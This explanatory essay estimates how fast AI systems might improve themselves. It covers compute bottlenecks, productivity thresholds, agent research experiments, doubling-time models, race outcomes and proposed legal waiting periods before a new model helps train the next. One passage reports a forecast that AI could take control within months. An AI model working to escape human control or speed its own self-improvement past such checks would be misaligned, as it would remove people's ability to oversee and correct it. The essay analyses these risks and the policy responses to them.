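AI researchers also need chips for experiments. If a lab's workforce grows a thousandfold and its chips don't, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument for taking this constraint seriously. If experiments and insight are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, acceleration lasts only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how complementary they are in AI research, but noted that complements are common in other parts of the economy.

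Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to provide an estimate. They measured the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start with equal weight, unlimited labour can only double the total research effort. In the terms of the growth formula, their results are:

| Value of σ | Effect of adding AI researchers to fixed chips | Condition for lasting acceleration |
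|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | They can replace experiments | λ greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | They help, but less and less | λ greater than β after reducing λ by compute's share of research |
| Below 1 | Research effort reaches a ceiling | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let a constant number of human researchers cause an explosion without help from AI. The middle case is also hard to meet. With a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, compute's share would have to be below about 28% for acceleration to occur.

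The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to substitute for each other. But the largest models also grew. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest model, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. On that assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The true value cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

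The estimates are less reliable than the gap between them suggests. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. Calculating the price of compute another way lowers the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

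Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu object that these algorithms also let the lab train a more capable final model with the same chips, and that an experiment scaled up to match that model needs as much compute as before. Both claims are correct, and the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. A lab can run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of full scale with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment.

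Small experiments can mislead because improvements that depend on scale may look unremarkable in them. AI researchers could partly compensate by checking the code for mistakes before a run, stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear, and choosing experiments more carefully. They could also work on prompts and on the software around a model, which take little compute to test. Forethought's best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4 if compute keeps growing and between 0.5 and 2 if it doesn't, so Forethought accepts that the objection has some force.

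How quickly AI systems could find improvements probably varies from one improvement to the next. An engineer can test a faster piece of code on one chip in minutes, while a new network design may need a large training run before anyone can trust it. With a fixed number of chips, a huge AI workforce would quickly find most of the small improvements that need little computing to test, then have to wait for chips to test the rest.

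Training takes time as well as chips. Chan and colleagues note that a large run can last three months or more. At ten times the recent pace, efficiency would double every two weeks, so a model's methods would be badly out of date before its training finished. Developers could keep improving a model they had already trained, or use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency cuts a two-month run to 20 days and leaves a tenfold gain to spend on a larger model.

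### Fifteen per cent for each point

Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that an AI company could check from its own records. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or compute. They calculate that this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

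The number comes from following a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency through one round of improvement. Going by how scores have risen with training compute, that gain adds 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points makes it about 1% more productive. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency, the same gain the round started with. If each point had a larger effect, each round would yield a larger gain than the last and progress would accelerate.

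Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point, which returns only about 0.6% for every 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point.

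Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only one part of research. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the 16 points would average about 4% a point. But the effect seems to be growing, and an average over 16 points doesn't show any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average about 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

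The threshold is uncertain too. The calculation uses a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold for all stages of training together. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would be about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Based on the calculation, a self-sustaining acceleration looks unlikely so far, but the possibility isn't remote. The calculation can't settle whether one has begun, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for research.

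An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half of a system's running cost, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make it 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half, and further work on that process can save almost nothing more. Tuning code also stops helping once the code uses a chip's full speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", especially in work that computers can check easily, such as making models faster to run.

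### What AI agents find now

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI is also getting better at choosing what to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite tests of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

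Some of the improvements agents find are very small. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Hanson had this kind of improvement in mind, though it would be valuable to a company that spends billions on training.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks as it redesigned an image-recognition network. The agent proposed a change, wrote the code, ran the experiment and kept the change only if the result improved. It tried about a hundred changes, one at a time, using 2,400 hours of chip time. Its first success accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain on a standard set of small images. Many minor improvements followed, and then dozens of attempts that produced no further gain.

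The stall ended after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers. They also let it change more of the code at about the same time, so the papers may not fully explain the improvement. Still, the result resembles the human nanoGPT speedrun, where most of the progress came from ideas somebody had already published. An agent that has to wait for other people's papers can't speed up much faster than the field that produces them. Millions of agents could produce that research themselves, but this experiment had only one agent.

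The agent was cautious partly because its instructions told it to discard every change without an immediate benefit. That rule also discards ideas that need a second change before they work. The agent followed it and mostly proposed safe next steps, so the researchers had to tell it to be bolder. Its final design was usable on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, but not among the best. The study covered only one agent and one problem, so it can't show how common these results are.

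The speedrun allows a more direct comparison between AI agents and people. By April 2026, METR had counted four recent records that contestants credited to AI agents, out of dozens overall. In Prime Intellect's tests, unassisted agents fell short of the human record. So agents could contribute to a project that experts had tuned for two years, but they had not replaced the experts.

In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing people and agents by cost. On a small budget, an agent may find more improvements than a person would, because it works quickly and cheaply. As the budget grows and the easy ideas run out, the person may become better value. METR calls the budget at which this happens the agent's *expenditure horizon*. For the speedrun, it very roughly estimates that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would cost about $170,000.

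An average price like this fits a steady supply of small improvements but not an occasional large idea. Brunborg's sixfold speed-up would have cost about $440,000 if it had been reached in steps of 1% at $2,500 each. To replace human researchers entirely, agents would need to find ideas of that size too, or enough small ones to compensate.

METR's comparison also leaves out people and agents working together. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study tests agents that work alone, while researchers usually decide when to use them. A person with good judgement and a cheap agent might outperform either one alone at any budget. Such a team would raise *L* in the growth formula but would still depend on the number of people, so it would not produce the runaway case by itself.

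### More code than finished work

Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

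Both could be true, because when improvements keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more research labour each year to maintain the same rate of progress. With Chan and colleagues' average values, efficiency that triples every year requires about 2.2 times as much labour every year. AI could supply most of that increase, and so be a major factor in the gains, without the rate rising. The October statement is still the better evidence on acceleration, because it reports a measured rate, and a real speed-up would eventually have to show in that rate.

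The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much research gets done. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but smaller than the increase in code.

Economists found a similar gap in ordinary software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Developers also have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. If these steps happen one after another and only coding became 2.8 times as fast, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding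 had taken a little over a third of the time. AI research has the same kinds of steps, plus experiments that take up chips for days or months. If agents only wrote more code, the other steps would soon limit progress, which would then depend on how well AI could do those too.

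## From the pace of improvement to the speed of takeoff

To work out the length of a takeoff from the pace of improvement, we also have to assume how much improvement the takeoff requires. Suppose the first working general system becomes far superhuman when developers have made it 1,000 times as efficient, which takes about ten doublings. Suppose too that efficiency initially grows threefold a year, a common estimate for language models, so the first doubling takes 7.6 months.

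If every doubling takes as long as the first, the takeoff lasts about 6.3 years. If each takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, because the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find, it lasts about 2.8 years. If each takes 1.25 times as long, it lasts about 21 years.

These cases look alike at first because the first two doublings together take 14, 15 or 17 months, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to reveal such a small difference. But the tenth doubling takes one month in the accelerating case and 4.7 years in the slowing one.

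The thousandfold distance is only an assumption, and other distances are easy to try. If the first doubling takes *T* and each one takes *q* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take:

total time = *T* × (1 − *q*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *q*)

| Gain needed | Doublings | Each takes 0.8 times as long | Constant pace | Each takes 1.25 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 5 | 2.1 years | 3.2 years | 5.2 years |
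| 1,000-fold | 10 | 2.8 years | 6.3 years | 21 years |
| 32,000-fold | 15 | 3.0 years | 9.5 years | 69 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 20 | 3.1 years | 12.6 years | 216 years |

The distance hardly matters if progress accelerates, but it matters greatly if progress slows down. In the accelerating case, even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 38 months, and the first three take up more than half of the 34 months.

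We can't tell from the past which column to use. The average values that Chan and colleagues collected for the growth formula imply a *q* of 0.76, which gives 2.5 years for ten doublings. The same history also fits a heavier parallel-work penalty and a *q* of 0.91, which gives 4.2 years. *q* could also change along the way. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before until the fifth, and the doublings then lengthen at the matching rate, all ten take 4.8 years.

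The starting pace may already be out of date. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If efficiency now doubles twice as fast, all the times in the table halve, and the thousandfold gain takes 17 months, 3.1 years or 10.5 years. But we can't tell from a single estimate of the pace whether the next doubling will take less time than the last.

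More chips would also shorten a takeoff. If growth in hardware and spending is included, effective compute rises 11.25-fold a year on Genewein and colleagues' lower figures. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 34 months without any acceleration, the same time as in the accelerating case with a fixed stock of chips.

### How long programs took to pass people

Scott Alexander was once convinced by the argument that AI would pass very quickly from the level of an ordinary person to that of a genius, because the two are close together on any scale that also includes a mouse. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, he describes data from Katja Grace of AI Impacts that count against this view.

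| Task | Range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional or superhuman | About 21 |
| Recognising images | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which defines the human range as an Elo rating of about 800 for beginners to 2882 for the best human on record. Programs then took about 11 more years to reach their best level as of 2020. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives only three years for the equivalent period in Go. The end point for StarCraft is uncertain because Korzekwa (2020) dates superhuman play to 2018, while a summary by AI Impacts describes the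 level reached as high professional.

These are histories of whole fields, so the times depend on both the distance covered and the pace of progress. For most of those 49 years, there were few chess programmers and their computers were slow. A general system would come out of an industry with far more money and people, so it could cover the same distance in much less time. The table is still evidence against the belief that the human range is too narrow to notice.

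AI progressed much faster in mathematics. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By October 2026 AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts worked through that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with the company's model Claude. The problem had been open for 167 years, and the announcement came 28 months after the Olympiad result.

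If effective compute grew 11- to 22-fold a year over those months, the whole advance required a roughly 280- to 1,400-fold increase. That is close to the thousandfold assumption, but the estimate is loose because it compares specialised olympiad systems with a general model and leaves out how much longer AI systems now think about each problem.

Other subjects may not follow mathematics, where computers can check the proofs. Alpöge also guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. An attempt to turn it into readable mathematics ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*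 (2026). So AI passed the best mathematicians at proving theorems before it could explain its proofs as well as they do. A takeoff ends only once AI outdoes large organisations at nearly everything, which may be much further away.

Greenblatt's estimates of the gap between skilled human and strongly superhuman performance range from 30-fold for a board game to about 38,000-fold for AI systems at the level of top experts. That is nearly the range from the first to the third row of the first table. The difference in time between the two is about a year in the accelerating case and more than six years at a constant pace.

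### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson estimated a similar distance in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how much more effective compute developers would need to go from training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to training AI that could do all of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

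He then worked out how quickly developers would cover that distance. With growing human investment and no help from AI, a simple calculation gave eight years, and a more careful simulation gave 12. When he let AI take over more and more of the research, the simulation gave five years. Across many runs with different inputs, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over 12 years.

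In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander described this kind of takeoff as both gradual and frightening. He compared it to Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down.

Davidson's three-year period ends roughly where the takeoff in the first table begins. He guessed that going from AI that matches professionals at everything to AI that far surpasses them would take less than a year. He reasoned that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and that AI matching professionals would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold.

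That guess depends heavily on the parallel-work penalty. If ten times the effort brings ten times the pace, a doubling takes 1.2 months and ten take a year. With λ at 0.5, the pace rises only 3.2-fold and ten doublings take 38 months. Finishing within a year would then require an AI workforce much larger than ten times today's effort, far fewer doublings, or a pace that keeps rising. Davidson's model also assumes data is not a constraint and ignores the delay between developing a system and using it. He said he had mostly studied the approach to human-level AI, not what comes after.

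Forethought addressed the later question in 2025. It estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, the midpoint between estimates of eight months for training a model and four for running one. If that pace stayed constant, efficiency would double ten times in five years.

### What the successors now expect

The best-known successor is the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the AI 2027 scenario. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*, AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute that takes. At first, this estimate came from extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo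 and Halstead said they now preferred to measure how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how quickly the extra speed doubles and project it forward until it reaches the level an automated coder would provide.

This is an improvement because it measures an effect on the work itself, but it still depends on companies' estimates of their own productivity, which may be too high.

In AI 2027, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens within a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would stretch that year to about 18 months. By July, a preliminary analysis had raised the 65% figure to 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also used 18 months, purely as an example, for the step from an automated coder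 to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

An 18-month takeoff needs stronger assumptions than the 34-month case. If the first doubling takes 7.6 months, ten doublings fit into 18 months only if each takes about 58% as long as the one before. If METR is right that the pace has already doubled, 80% is enough.

METR's estimate also changed the group's forecasts. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over the best team of human researchers working without AI. In February the group had thought events were well behind the scenario, so one new estimate can move its dates a long way.

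Christiano has also changed his forecast, after years of arguing for a gradual takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI could take control within six to twelve months, and he has called for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical.

### Who is left in the race at the end

Suppose every developer follows the same path over the ten doublings, and a rival simply starts later. When the leader finishes, its system is more efficient than the rival's by these factors:

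| Each doubling takes | Three-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as long | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| The same time | 1.3 | 3 |
| 0.8 times as long | 5.6 | 71 |

A *slow and shared* takeoff follows if improvements keep getting harder to find, experiments need scarce chips, and methods spread within months. In 2008, Hanson expected something like this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes one way it could happen. In its model, new methods come from experiments, so progress depends on the supply of computing power. If compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can handle also grows half as fast. The model rules out runaway software progress by assumption, so its results can't be evidence against such progress.

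Compute growth may well slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of their returns will increase spending step by step, and that larger projects take longer to complete. A first general system would weaken the first reason, since its owner could show investors what they were paying for.

In a *fast and shared* takeoff, AI researchers speed up progress at several companies at about the same time. This requires doubling times to get shorter, and rivals to have similar numbers of chips and learn each other's methods quickly. Christiano's older account mostly fits here, because his gradual takeoff was still quick. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. After a fast takeoff, a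 three-month lead would leave the rival's system 5.6 times less efficient, which the rival could make up for with about six times as many chips. The takeoff would therefore be shared among a handful of very rich companies, and everyone else would be using their products.

The third outcome is *fast and held by one developer*. This happens if the leader starts a year ahead, or if its own research sets off an acceleration that rivals can't yet start. The leader must also keep its methods and best models to itself. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away, and with Shulman's copied engineers it could do so without the rest of the field. Byrnes's little-known kind of AI could also lead to this outcome. In the table, a twelve-month lead becomes a 71-fold advantage, far more than a rival could make up with chips.

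If the takeoff is fast, the second outcome seems more likely than the third, because companies with similar resources currently lead one another by a few months. But those leads are based on released models, and a company that kept its best systems to itself could be further ahead.

A single developer would find it harder to keep a slow takeoff to itself. Over 21 years, staff would leave, patents would expire and rivals would have time to find the same improvements themselves.

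### What a waiting period would add

The calculation so far assumes that developers go as fast as they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a legally required waiting period before a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities can help improve future frontier models. He suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency lengthen it substantially. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding the work. He thinks AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon.

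Suppose each of the ten doublings produces a new model. There would be a delay before the first general system, and each of its first nine successors, could help develop the next model. If all research stopped during these ten delays, they would add 20 to 30 months in total.

But research would continue during the wait, because the rule applies only to the newest model and a company could keep using the one before it. That model is half as efficient, so the same chips can run only half as many AI researchers. With λ at 0.5, progress continues at 71% of its full pace. A 60-day wait then delays progress by about 18 days and a 90-day wait by about 26, which adds up to roughly six to nine months over the takeoff.

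| Each doubling takes | No wait | 60 to 90 days, older model keeps working | 60 to 90 days, all research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long | 2.8 years | 3.3 to 3.5 years | 4.5 to 5.3 years |
| The same time | 6.3 years | 6.8 to 7.0 years | 8.0 to 8.8 years |
| 1.25 times as long | 21.0 years | 21.5 to 21.7 years | 22.6 to 23.4 years |

The delay is about the same length in each case, but it lengthens a fast takeoff by about a fifth and a slow one hardly at all. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of such rules, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have little reason to oppose them.

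More detailed modelling gives similar results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a fully automated AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

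Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for itself. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company maintains it throughout the takeoff. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, a delay Amodei called very substantial in such a close race. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

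### Objections to the wait

Many critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days only if nothing else advanced in the meantime. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland believes it would take many years to make the risk very small, so the United States needs a deal with China. His group had called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and in August it had proposed a nine-month lag.

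Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that its benefits are too large to give up. Competition also explains why Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone. By the calculation above, a company that was alone in waiting 60 to 90 days would lose six to nine months over a whole takeoff, more than the usual gap between the leading companies. A law binding all of them would not change their order, but would still let developers in other countries catch up.

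Others object because the call to slow down comes from a leading AI company. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. That is a good argument against letting the companies decide how long to wait, but a weaker one against a rule that a government agency sets and enforces, which is what Amodei now proposes. Even so, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the reception outside Anthropic has been chilly.

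A delay can also come at the wrong time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that stopping and restarting before the most dangerous period may not lengthen that period and could shorten it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes a related argument that progress speeds up after a limit on training compute if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the limit and developers can catch up to where they would have been. Both worries apply more to a single pause than to a wait repeated for every model. In the accelerating case, the last doublings take about a month each, and a 90-day wait would keep a company's research two generations behind its newest model just when progress was fastest.

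Enforcement looks like the harder problem. In December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that contains a wait of unspecified length. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but point out that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ calculations. Methods improve so quickly that a new model below that limit could beat the older, larger ones that a company would otherwise have to use. Companies might also get startups to do the research with their newest models and then benefit from the results.

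Small improvements are another problem for Amodei's version, which covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and use each one immediately. Ten successive improvements of 7% amount to roughly a doubling. The California bill avoids this by restarting the clock whenever a developer changes a frontier model's weights, but improvements to the software around the model don't change the weights and so wouldn't restart it.
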